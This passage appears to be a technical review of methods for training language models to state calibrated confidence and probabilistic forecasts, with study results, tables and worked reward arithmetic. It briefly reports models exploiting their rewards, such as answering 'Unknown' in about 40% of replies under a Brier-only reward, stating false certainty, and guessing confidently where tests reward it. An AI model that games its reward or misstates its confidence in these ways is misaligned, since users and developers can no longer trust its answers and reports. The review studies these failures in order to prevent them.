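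The rule shows the answer for every threshold up to q. These thresholds contribute q to the average if the answer is right and −q if it is wrong. For thresholds above q the rule declines, and their contribution is the integral of 2t − 1 from q to 1, which is q − q². The total is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, or

reward = 2qc − q².

The RLCR reward, c − (q − c)², expands to c − q² + 2qc − c². Because c is always 0 or 1, c² equals c, so the reward simplifies to 2qc − q².

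In this derivation, the reward is the average benefit to users whose tolerance for error is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A different mix of users gives a different proper score. Wu and colleagues also tried a mix with most users' tolerances near 0 or 1, which leads to a log score with a floor and a ceiling on the stated confidence. With the floor, a deliberately wrong answer never scores higher than an honest attempt.

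### Did the confidence become more informative?

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used the same reward with Llama-3-8B on factual questions. Three groups have now tested this reward function on different models.

A model can lower its calibration error just by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. A better test is whether its Brier score is lower than the score for that constant confidence, which is a(1 − a) for a model with accuracy a. In the table, "before" means before reinforcement learning, and the last column gives the score for always stating the trained model's accuracy.

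| Study and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Brier before | Brier after | Brier for a constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 39.7% | 62.1% | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Damani and colleagues, six other sets | 53.3% | 56.2% | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics (trained separately) | 56.1% | 72.7% | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Guo and colleagues, factual questions | 34.5% | 35.8% | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
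| Wu and colleagues, hard mathematics | 29.1% | 39.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Wu and colleagues, obscure facts | 6.2% | 5.8% | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

In the first five rows, the trained models beat the constant answer, so their confidence carried information. But the constant answer would have achieved most of the improvement in those rows. On HotpotQA, for example, the Brier score fell from 0.53 to 0.21, and a model with the same accuracy that always gave 62% confidence would have scored 0.24.

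The ranking score is the chance that a random right answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, so a score of 0.5 means that stated confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. RLCR raised the score from 0.54 to 0.69 on HotpotQA and from 0.54 to 0.68 on the six other datasets.

Some of this information was available without RLCR. Damani and colleagues used token probabilities to rank the answers of the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward. This ranking scored 0.72 on HotpotQA, slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence, but only 0.60 on the six other sets. RLCR may therefore have taught the model to state information that its token probabilities already contained on HotpotQA, and on unfamiliar questions it may have added information beyond what those probabilities contained.

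The reward mattered more than the prompt, which asked the RLCR model to analyze its uncertainty before giving a number. The same prompt lowered the calibration error of the model trained with the ordinary reward only from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA. The RLCR model's error was 0.03 with the analysis and 0.09 without it.

#### Strong ranking in mathematics, weak calibration on facts

Wu and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. They report a ranking score of 0.715 before training, 0.786 after training with the right-or-wrong reward, and 0.902 after training with the combined reward. GPT-5, a much larger model from 2025, solved far more of the problems but had a ranking score of 0.706.

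After training, the same small model answered only 5.8% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. Its ranking score rose from 0.561 to 0.704, so its confidence became more informative, but its calibration error was 0.459. If the model was overconfident at every level, its average confidence fell from about 88% before training to about 52% after, on questions it almost always got wrong. Wu and colleagues describe its calibration as comparable to that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had an error of 0.451 but answered 54.5% of questions correctly.

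#### Confidence that still varies too little

Training reduced the average confidence of Guo and colleagues' model from 86.9% to 40.3%, while its accuracy was about 36%. The share of its wrong answers given with confidence above 70% fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. Guo and colleagues report that the calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, but 0.383 must be too low, since average confidence before training was 52 points above accuracy. In their other evaluations, the calibration error after training ranged from 0.036 to 0.133.

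The lower numbers were also more informative. When the trained model stated at least 70% confidence on a question, it answered correctly in 78% of repeated attempts, compared with 24% before training. When it stated less than 30%, it was right 10% of the time.

However, the model's confidence still varied too little with difficulty. Guo and colleagues publish its average confidence for right and wrong answers separately on each of five test sets, so one can calculate its overall average on each set. On the hardest set, the model was right 14% of the time and its average confidence was 23%. On TriviaQA, the easiest, it was right 68% of the time and its average confidence was 48%. The model had been overconfident on TriviaQA before training and was now underconfident by about 20 points.

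### Scoring every possible number

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the Brier score in ordinary fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. After the model answers a question, the method takes the probability it assigns to each possible confidence from 0 to 100. The training penalty is the average of the Brier scores for these numbers, weighted by their probabilities. If the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to "90" and 0.3 to "50", and its answer is wrong, the penalty is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.64. Li and colleagues prove that the expected penalty is lowest when all the probability is on the number closest to the true chance that the answer is right.

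They trained three models on 2,000 HotpotQA questions each, which took about four minutes on four GPUs. They then tested the models on HotpotQA and four other datasets, and the table shows averages over all five.

| Model | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | Ranking score before | Ranking score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
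| Ministral 8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

Both measures improved for every model on every set, so ConfTuner did more than lower the models' stated confidence. Before training, Ministral's stated confidence had ranked answers hardly better than chance. But some of the gains were tiny, and Qwen still had a calibration error of 0.42 on HotpotQA, even though it had trained on that kind of question.

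The training also improved how the model expressed confidence in words, which matters because people seldom ask assistants for a percentage. Li and colleagues told the trained Llama model to express its uncertainty while answering, without asking for a number. It wrote phrases such as "I'm fairly certain, but there's a chance I could be mistaken", and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each phrase implied. By these estimates, the average calibration error fell from 0.191 for the untrained model to 0.148, and the ranking score rose from 0.624 to 0.682.

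A trained model can also rate another model's answers. After ConfTuner training, Llama rated GPT-4o's answers with a calibration error of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own ratings. The ranking scores were closer, at 0.628 for Llama and 0.595 for GPT-4o.

### Numbers the model never tries

A scoring rule in the reward can improve only the confidence values that the model produces during training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that this is a serious limit, because models start with their confidence clustered at a few high values. They had three models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B, answer many mathematics problems ten times each. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 50%, and confidence was clustered at high values even for wrong answers.

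They then trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR. Its calibration error fell, but its ranking score did not rise during training, and it kept using only a few different confidence values per question. It had shifted from some of its usual values to others, which was enough to bring its average confidence closer to its accuracy. On the harder of two mathematics tests, the trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower than on the easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

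Wang and colleagues explain this with a formula for how strongly training changes the model's tendency to state a given number:

change = (probability of stating the number) × (its expected reward − the average reward).

If the model almost never states a number, the first factor is close to zero, so the change is tiny even if that number would score much higher than the usual ones.

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 95% confidence with probability 0.99 and 30% with probability 0.01. Leaving out the reward for a right answer, which is the same whichever confidence the model states, the expected reward is −0.63 for stating 95% and −0.21 for stating 30%. The push toward 30% is then 0.99 × 0.01 × 0.42, or about 0.004. If the model started by stating each number half the time, the push would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.42, or about 0.1, which is 25 times as strong.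 In practice the model may get no push at all, because if it writes eight replies to a question, there is a 92% chance that none of them states 30%.

ConfTuner avoids part of this problem because its penalty covers all the confidence numbers, even those the model did not write. But the same formula applies to its training, so the probabilities of very unlikely numbers still change slowly.

Guo and colleagues' results fit this explanation. After training, their Llama model used only seven different confidence values, and a Qwen model trained the same way used eight. In a test of 500 questions, the Llama model never stated a confidence from 30% up to 50%.

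### CalibSFT: spreading the numbers before reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, fine-tunes the model on examples before reinforcement learning. The model first answers each training question 50 times. Each answer then gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a problem in 60% of its attempts, the target is 80% for right answers and 30% for wrong ones. Since 60% of the answers are right, the average target is still 60%. A model that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones would do best to state 60% for all of them.

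The model answers many questions correctly either every time or never, so 61% of the targets are exactly 0 or 1. To keep the model's stated confidence from clustering at those two values, Wang and colleagues chose equal numbers of examples for each target value. Fine-tuning teaches the model to state the target confidence whether its answer is right or wrong, but to imitate only the reasoning that led to right answers.

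They tested Qwen3-8B with and without this step on eight mathematics sets, similar to the training problems, and eight sets of other questions.

| Training | Math accuracy | Math ranking score | Math Brier score | Other accuracy | Other ranking score | Other Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 45.4% | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.82 | 0.14 | 44.0% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
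| CalibSFT | 58.5% | 0.80 | 0.17 | 46.4% | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.86 | 0.13 | 45.7% | 0.71 | 0.23 |

RLCR without CalibSFT raised the ranking score in mathematics from 0.72 to 0.82, which is hard to reconcile with the flat ranking score during training. The increase suggests that bunching limits reinforcement learning but does not prevent it from making confidence more informative.

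On the other questions, RLCR's Brier score was 0.31, worse than the roughly 0.25 from stating the same confidence every time. Applying CalibSFT first improved the score to 0.23, but the model's confidence on unfamiliar questions was still little more informative than its average accuracy.

CalibSFT also made confidence follow difficulty more closely. For RLCR, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy rose from 0.77 to 0.96 across the eight mathematics sets and from 0.51 to 0.73 across the other eight. Wang and colleagues also tried CalibSFT with four other reinforcement learning methods, and each time it improved the average ranking score and Brier score on both groups.

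### Does better confidence cost accuracy?

Under the combined reward's formula, the most likely answer always has the highest expected reward, so training with it should not reduce accuracy. Damani and colleagues found almost no loss. The combined reward gave 62.1% accuracy on HotpotQA and 72.7% in mathematics, compared with 63.0% and 72.9% for the right-or-wrong reward.

But the formula describes the best possible behavior, which training may not reach. Suppose all of a model's replies to a hard problem are wrong. Under the right-or-wrong reward, they all score 0, so the model learns nothing from them. Under the combined reward, a wrong reply with 5% confidence scores higher than one with 95%, so training makes the whole low-confidence reply more likely, including its mistaken reasoning. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that improving accuracy and improving calibration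 conflict during training, and proposes a method called DCPO that separates them.

Lee and Lee (2026) repeated the comparison in *RL-ARC* and found a larger loss of accuracy. In mathematics, models trained with RLCR scored lower than those trained with the right-or-wrong reward, by 2.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B, and 7.4 points for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. But in Wang and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-8B, RLCR was 1.2 points more accurate in mathematics than the right-or-wrong reward, and DCPO was slightly less accurate than RLCR. The effect on accuracy seems to depend on the model and the details of the training.

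Lee and Lee's method, RL-ARC, has the model state its confidence that its reasoning is sound as well as its confidence in its answer. The reward is the RLCR reward minus a penalty. The penalty grows with the squared difference between the two confidences if the answer is right, and with the square of the confidence in the reasoning if the answer is wrong.

| Model and test | RLCR accuracy | RL-ARC accuracy | RLCR ranking score | RL-ARC ranking score | RLCR Brier score | RL-ARC Brier score |
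|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 54.8% | 56.5% | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, other questions | 46.0% | 47.3% | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 66.0% | 66.1% | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-8B, other questions | 51.0% | 51.6% | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

RL-ARC recovered most of the accuracy that RLCR had lost with Qwen2.5-7B. But neither method made that model's confidence much more informative than it was before training, when its ranking score in mathematics was 0.58. On the other questions, both methods scored worse than a constant answer. RL-ARC improved ranking substantially only for Qwen3-8B in mathematics.

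RL-ARC's reward is also no longer a proper score. When an answer might be wrong, the model can reduce the expected penalty by understating both numbers. For example, if both parts of the penalty had a weight of 1, the best confidence to state for an answer with an 80% chance of being right would be about 69%. This incentive to understate can improve the calibration of an overconfident model, which may partly explain why RL-ARC's calibration errors were lower than RLCR's. It would make an already calibrated model underconfident.

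## What happens when forecasting models are trained on real outcomes?

Training on real outcomes usually makes a model's forecasts more accurate and better calibrated, but no study has clearly shown that it corrects hedging toward fifty percent. One version of the training made a model give probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 for uncertain events, and another left models answering 50% to every question. The results seem to depend largely on small details of the reward.

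### How the training works

Events that happened after a model's training data ended make good forecasting exercises, because the developer can look up the outcome and the model has never seen it. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Future-as-Label*.

The developer picks a date before the outcome was known and gives the model a question, often with news from before that date. The model writes some reasoning and a probability. The reward is usually the negative of the Brier score. Training then works as it does for stated confidence. Most of the studies below use a version of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares a group of replies to the same question.

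News from after the chosen date can reveal the answer, and so can a carelessly written question. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had a language model write questions from news articles, and over 40% of the questions it selected contained the answer. Training on the questions without removing these leaks made their model worse at forecasting.

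### Why one outcome is a noisy teacher

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025), an Oxford thesis, gives the example of asking whether a die will land on 6. The right forecast is 1/6, but because the outcome is always yes or no, that forecast never earns the full reward.

| Forecast | Brier score if it lands on 6 | Brier score if it does not | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
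| 1/6 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.139 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.167 |

A forecast of 0% scores better than the correct forecast on five rolls out of six. The correct forecast scores better on average only because 0% scores so badly on the remaining roll.

Every forecast in a group is scored against the same outcome, so a single question always pushes the model toward 0% or 100%, never toward a probability in between, such as 1/6. The model can learn the right probability only from many similar questions whose pushes balance out.

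Training on real outcomes corrects large hedges more easily than small ones. Suppose events of some kind happen 85% of the time. It takes about 33 questions for a forecast of 85% to outscore a forecast of 60% by two standard errors, and about 800 if the other forecast is 80%.

Levy measured the effect of this noise on simulated questions, which were school mathematics problems with known answers between 25 and 75. Levy rewarded one copy of a small Qwen model for getting close to the answer. For a second copy, Levy treated each answer as a probability and replaced it with a random outcome, so an answer of 30 became 100 about 30% of the time and 0 otherwise. Levy rewarded a third copy only for using the right format.

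After 512 problems, the first copy gave the original answer about 75% of the time and the third about 67.5%. The second copy averaged about 65% over several runs, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. It had learned nothing useful from the random outcomes and may have become slightly worse. But the model could already solve most of the problems, so noise could harm it more than it would harm a model learning to forecast. Levy thinks models can learn from outcomes, but orders of magnitude more slowly than from true probabilities.

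Levy also tried real questions from Manifold and Metaculus, and let the models read Wikipedia articles as they stood on the forecast date. The models consistently ended up answering 50% to every question, which Levy blames on noise in the outcomes. Forecasting questions usually resolve "no", so even a constant forecast at the base rate would probably have scored better. In a note added in October 2026, Levy says that a flaw other researchers had since found in the training method weakens these results.

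Noise could also lead a model to learn little more than the base rate. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that rewards based only on outcomes may encourage this. The model can learn about the base rate from every question in the training set, but only a few questions help it learn what a particular poll or court filing implies.

### How a scaling step produced false certainty

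Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from Polymarket, and in later runs on another 100,000 written by a language model. They included news headlines with each question and used each question only once, because repeated passes led the model to memorize the outcomes. The table shows the results on 1,265 later questions.

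| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Trained model, modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| The same model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |

The combined forecasts were significantly more accurate than o1's, though combining forecasts usually improves accuracy by itself. The modified GRPO model's lead over o1 was not statistically significant. Both trained models were better calibrated than o1, but both were well behind the market.

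An earlier attempt with standard GRPO went badly, producing a model that put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, with many at exactly 0 or 1. On whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model's reasoning described the probability as "extremely low, almost zero", but its answer was 0.000. Its output on another question included "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1." The reasoning contained doubt that the number left out, which is the opposite of hedging.

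The cause was probably that standard GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This makes the differences about equally large for every question, which is harmless for many tasks but distorts a proper scoring rule.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model makes two forecasts, 70% and 100%. If the event happens, the 100% forecast scores better by 0.09. If the event doesn't happen, the 100% forecast scores worse by 0.51. On average the 100% forecast scores worse by 0.09, so training should discourage it. After scaling, however, the gain and the loss count equally. Because the 100% forecast scores better 70% of the time, training encourages it. This has the same effect as penalizing the distance between forecast and outcome instead of its square.

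Bereket and Leskovec described this problem for yes-or-no events in 2025. *AlphaBet* extends the analysis to questions with more than two possible outcomes, where scaling can also flatten the forecasts or shift probability between outcomes. In its experiments with GLM-4.5-Air, a large open model, scaling made the Brier and log scores steadily worse during training. Most of the decline was in calibration, and the forecasts became too extreme. Tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the decline, because the model's favored outcome was right about as often as before.

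Scaling doesn't readily explain why Levy's models settled on 50%, since for yes-or-no questions it should usually push forecasts the other way.

When Turtel and colleagues removed the scaling, the share of forecasts below 10% or above 90% fell from 39.3% to 7.9%, but the model began mixing Chinese with English and writing fragments of nonsense. After they added penalties for foreign text, gibberish and missing explanations, and trained on the larger set of questions, the share was 13.1% and nonsense was rarer. A lower share is not necessarily better, because some events are almost certain.

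### Why a model learned to answer "Unknown"

Another weakness of training on yes-or-no questions is that bad reasoning often leads to the right side of 50%. Chandak and colleagues therefore trained mainly on open-ended questions, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date. A model is unlikely to name the right person by luck. Their model, OpenForecaster, gives its best guess about a future event and a verbalized confidence, which is its stated probability that the guess is right.

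They compared three rewards on a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters:

- **Accuracy only.** With this right-or-wrong reward, the model's confidence became so poorly calibrated that it would have scored better by stating zero confidence every time.
- **Brier only.** This was the RLCR reward under another name, 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. The model answered "Unknown" with confidence near zero in about 40% of its replies.
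- **Accuracy plus Brier.** This added 1 to the second reward for every right answer. The share of "Unknown" replies fell to about 4%. Accuracy was higher than with the second reward, and the Brier score was about equal.

An answer of "Unknown" with zero confidence earns 0 under all three rewards. Suppose the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right and the model states 10%. Under the second reward, the guess earns 0.19 if right and −0.01 if wrong, for an average of 0.01, which is hardly better than "Unknown". Adding the accuracy term raises the average to 0.11.

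Slight overconfidence strengthens the incentive to answer "Unknown." If the model states 30% for the same guess, it averages −0.03 under the second reward, so "Unknown" is the better reply. Under this reward, guessing beats "Unknown" only if the stated confidence is less than twice the guess's true chance of being right. With the accuracy term, the overconfident guess still earns 0.07 on average.

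The accuracy term doesn't depend on the confidence the model states, so adding it doesn't encourage the model to overstate its confidence. It only makes the model more likely to name an answer. Chandak and colleagues suggest this matters because a model that keeps answering "Unknown" gets no feedback on which of its guesses would have been right.

The 40% result shows that hedging can move from a model's probabilities to its answers. The model was right to give "Unknown" almost no chance of being correct, but by answering "Unknown" it withheld guesses that contained some information. Neither a calibration test nor a calibration slope would have detected this.

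The training also improved calibration on questions that weren't about the future, including a test of obscure facts and one of graduate-level science. But training only on open-ended questions did not improve the model's forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, so the final version was trained on both kinds.

The recipe may not suit models that do their own research. *AlphaBet* applied it to GLM-4.5-Air and tested the trained model as an agent that searches for news. The model's Brier score rose from 0.731 to 0.765 on one benchmark but fell from 0.612 to 0.583 on another. It searched and read less than the original model, perhaps because it had been trained on preselected articles.

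### Brier score or log score?

In a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines, the forecasting company Mantic described training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this happen before that date?" Training raised the model's Metaculus baseline score, on which a constant 50% earns 0, from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro. This is equivalent to raising the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the actual outcomes from 65% to 69%.

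Training added 7 points when Mantic's system researched each question in advance and gave the model a tool for describing when an event might occur, but only 3 points without these. If the original model's main fault had been shading every number toward 50%, one might expect training to fix much of it with or without the research.

The comparison with Gemini may overstate how well the trained model forecasts. The model was trained on questions from August 2024 to December 2025 and tested on questions from the second quarter of 2025, so training could have taught it facts from after the test period. Turtel and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only on questions with forecast dates after all the training questions had resolved.

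Mantic used the Brier score as its reward because training was less stable with the log score. Mantic suggests that the Brier score is more stable because it is bounded. With an unbounded score, a few surprising outcomes can dominate an update.

The log score can work as a reward if the developer limits its range. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* compares five proper scores as rewards for the same model, gpt-oss-120b, with every forecast kept between 0.1% and 99.9%. The table shows three of the five. The ranking score here compares forecasts for events that happened with forecasts for events that did not.

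| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Proper score concentrated near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

The Brier and log rewards gave nearly the same accuracy. The reward in the last row is also proper, but it penalizes mistakes mainly near 50%. The penalty for stating 15% when the true probability is 5% is tiny, so training does little to correct such forecasts. The model trained with this reward had the highest calibration error of the five. A proper score gives the best expected result for honest forecasts, but a model will learn to make them only where the penalty for dishonest ones is large enough to affect training. Most of these results come from one training run per reward, so small differences mean little.

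### Training on probabilities instead of outcomes

A developer can reduce the noise by replacing the outcome with an estimate of the event's probability, such as a market price. Prices are also available immediately, so the developer does not have to wait for the events. Levy gave small Qwen models news summaries for the 512 most-traded Polymarket questions and rewarded them for matching the current price. On the last 128 questions, models of three sizes all ended up closer to the market price than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model without this training.

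But this result measures how well the models imitate the market, not how well they predict events. If market prices are too close to 50%, as Le found for political prices on Kalshi, the models will learn to hedge.

In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a model to estimate the chance that the team with the ball would win an American football game, given the current situation. Rewarding the model based on the game's actual result failed, and they then rewarded it for matching the share of past games that teams had won from similar situations. That share is less noisy than a single result. If it is 70% and comes from 100 independent games, its standard error is about 5 percentage points, whereas a single result has a standard deviation of 46 points.

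Their 7-billion-parameter model became as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a leading model without special training. However, its Brier score only matched those of the leading model and a simple table of past results. The market was slightly more accurate because it used live information about the game.

This reward discourages decisive forecasts. Suppose a team's quarterback has just been injured, but the past frequencies don't account for injuries. A model that lowers its forecast of the team's chance of winning because of the injury gets a smaller reward. Past frequencies also exist only for events that have happened many times in similar form, which rules out most questions about politics.

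Singh and colleagues also found that ordinary training corrupted the model's written reasoning and left incoherent arguments. When a forecast happens to be close to the outcome, training strengthens the whole reply, including any bad argument in it. That argument could then mislead a user who reads the reasoning to decide whether to trust a forecast of 85%, even if the 85% is well calibrated.

Their remedy was to apply the training only to the final number, or to have the model answer without reasoning. With the first option, the forecast still followed from the reasoning. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) instead grades the intermediate steps as well, and penalizes changing a probability without support.

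### Did the training correct hedging?

*AlphaBet* provides the strongest evidence that training on outcomes improves how models report probabilities. It divides a forecaster's error into an information gap, caused by missing available evidence, and a reporting gap, caused by stating a probability that doesn't match the evidence the forecaster has. Hedging toward fifty percent is part of the reporting gap.

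To separate the two, the researchers saved the articles that GLM-4.5-Air found before training and those it found after, then had both versions of the model forecast from each set. The Brier scores for these forecasts add up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so they are higher than the ones above. Giving every outcome the same probability scores 0.771.

| Articles | Model before training | Model after training |
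|---|---|---|
| None | 0.801 | 0.765 |
| Found before training | 0.702 | 0.642 |
| Found after training | 0.686 | 0.628 |

Given the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better. Better articles improved the score by only about 0.015, so most of the gain came from how the model used the articles.

Without articles, the original model scored worse than equal probabilities would have, so its forecasts were too confident for the information it had. The later gain may have come partly from making forecasts less extreme and partly from using the articles more carefully, so it doesn't mean the original model had been hedging.

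A similar doubt applies to the comparison of scoring rules. The trained versions of gpt-oss-120b gave low probabilities more often than the original did. This may be because training reduced hedging, or because it corrected a bias toward "yes", since only 28.5% of the test questions resolved "yes". Training on outcomes would correct either fault.

Outcome training can also leave a model overconfident. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a web-searching Qwen model on about 2,100 Polymarket questions, using the Brier score. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. Its Brier score was 0.254, about the same as Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, but both were slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25. The questions were hard because the researchers kept only those that the market priced between 10% and 90%, but the market price scored 0.189.

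The formula applied earlier to GPT-4's forecasts in the Metaculus tournament shows that, for any forecaster that scores worse than 0.25, the best correction moves every forecast more than halfway to 50%. By this measure, the trained model and Claude Opus 4.5 were both still far too confident.

Most of the studies above began with models that were overconfident or leaned toward "yes", so they could hardly show whether training cures hedging. One small experiment, *inkling-calibration*, began with a model whose forecasts were too close to the average. A developer trained the model, Inkling, to estimate the chance of winning a poker hand, using true odds from a program that solves the game. Training with the Brier score did not correct this bias toward the average, although the experiment was only a brief pilot.

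## How can decisiveness be rewarded without causing overconfidence?

Developers can reward decisiveness without causing overconfidence by rewarding a model for giving information rather than for stating extreme probabilities. When a question has a known outcome, a proper scoring rule already does this. Short factual answers and ordinary prose need other grading rules, and some questions about values may not call for a probability.

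### A bonus for bold forecasts

A developer who wants fewer answers near 50% might simply pay for distance from 50%. Suppose the reward is the negative of the Brier score plus b times the distance between the stated probability q and 0.5. If the model believes the probability is p, and p is above 0.5, its expected reward for stating any q above 0.5 is

−p(1 − p) − (q − p)² + b(q − 0.5).

This is highest at q = p + b/2. With b = 0.3, the model does best by adding 15 percentage points to every belief above 50% and subtracting 15 from every belief below it.

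| What the model believes | What it should state to earn the most |
|---|---|
| 50% | 65% or 35% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 75% | 90% |
| 85% or more | 100% |

A model trained this way would never give a probability between 35% and 65%, even for a coin flip. Its forecasts would look decisive, but events it put at 75% would happen 60% of the time. Overstating a probability by 15 points raises the expected Brier score by 0.0225.

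Adding the bonus when the forecast is on the right side of 50%, and subtracting it when the forecast is on the wrong side, distorts forecasts less. For a belief p, the best report is then p + b(p − 0.5). With b = 0.3, a coin flip stays at 50% and a belief of 60% becomes 63%, but a belief of 85% becomes an overconfident 95.5%.

A bonus that depends only on the stated probability q will reward misreporting for some beliefs, unless the bonus is the same for every q. When q matches the model's belief, a tiny change in q has almost no effect on the expected Brier score, so even a slight bonus for moving q gives a dishonest report a better expected total score.

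The bonus is also unnecessary, because the Brier score already penalizes hedging. A model that says 60% when its evidence supports 85% scores 0.0625 worse on average than if it had said 85%. If a model keeps hedging after training with that score, the more likely causes are that the outcomes are noisy or that the model rarely tries better probabilities.

### Measuring information instead of boldness

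To see whether a forecast was informative, a developer can compare its Brier score with the score for stating the base rate. If r is the base rate, the expected improvement is

(p − r)² − (q − p)².

An honest forecaster scores (p − r)² on average, where p is the probability the evidence supports and r is the base rate. This score is large only when the evidence justifies moving far from the base rate. Suppose 20% of similar events happen, but the evidence on this one supports 85%. On average, a forecast of 85% scores 0.42, 60% scores 0.36, and 100% scores 0.40. If the evidence supports only 20%, a forecast of 50% scores −0.09.

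Subtracting the base rate's score does not change which forecast is best. It has no effect on training that compares several replies to the same question, because every reply's reward changes by the same amount. It is useful for evaluation, where it shows whether a model's forecasts score better than the base rate, which anyone could give without reading the question closely.

Dividing by the base rate's score on each question, instead of subtracting it, would distort forecasts in a new way. If the base rate is 10%, a forecaster who believes the probability is 50% would get the best expected ratio by stating about 1%. The ratio avoids this problem only when it compares averages over a whole set of questions.

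A proper score already rewards gathering evidence. If a model's honest forecast is 50% before it searches the news and will be either 85% or 15% afterward, searching improves its expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.1275. A developer who penalizes long searches should therefore keep the penalty for this one below 0.1225, or the model will learn to stop at 50%.

### Grading "I don't know"

Most tests of language models score answers the same way as the right-or-wrong reward described earlier, so they also favor guessing over "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is why models still confidently state falsehoods after post-training. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

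Kalai and colleagues compare two hypothetical models with the same knowledge. One admits when it is unsure, and the other always guesses. The guesser gets some extra answers right by luck and ranks higher on every right-or-wrong test, so developers who train toward such tests end up with guessers. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, allowed partial credit, but under its grading instructions such a reply might still rank below a fair answer containing false statements. They doubt that adding more tests for falsehoods will help while the main tests reward guessing.

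They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question. A wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" would lose none. Wu, Liu and colleagues later tried this scoring in training. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. The paper lists 2 points for 75%, but its formula gives 3. Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties.

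Stating the threshold matters because a model otherwise has no information about how heavily the test penalizes wrong answers. If the threshold is hidden, a model that answers often will do best when the penalty is low, and one that often abstains will do best when it is high. If the threshold is stated, one model can do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers.

Kalai and colleagues support this with logic and their survey of tests, but they did not run an experiment that changed the grading and measured the effect on a model. The closest experimental support comes from Damani and colleagues, whose model came to state nearly 100% confidence in everything after they trained it with a right-or-wrong reward.

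But stating a threshold may not be enough. The model that Wu, Liu and colleagues trained this way declined about equally often whatever the threshold. The rule also loses information, because at a threshold of 75%, an answer with a 76% chance of being right is treated the same as one with a 99% chance. Kalai and colleagues call the division into right, wrong and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", but defend it as a practical improvement on having no third option. Long replies are even harder to grade this way, since a biography with one false date among thirty true ones would count as wrong.

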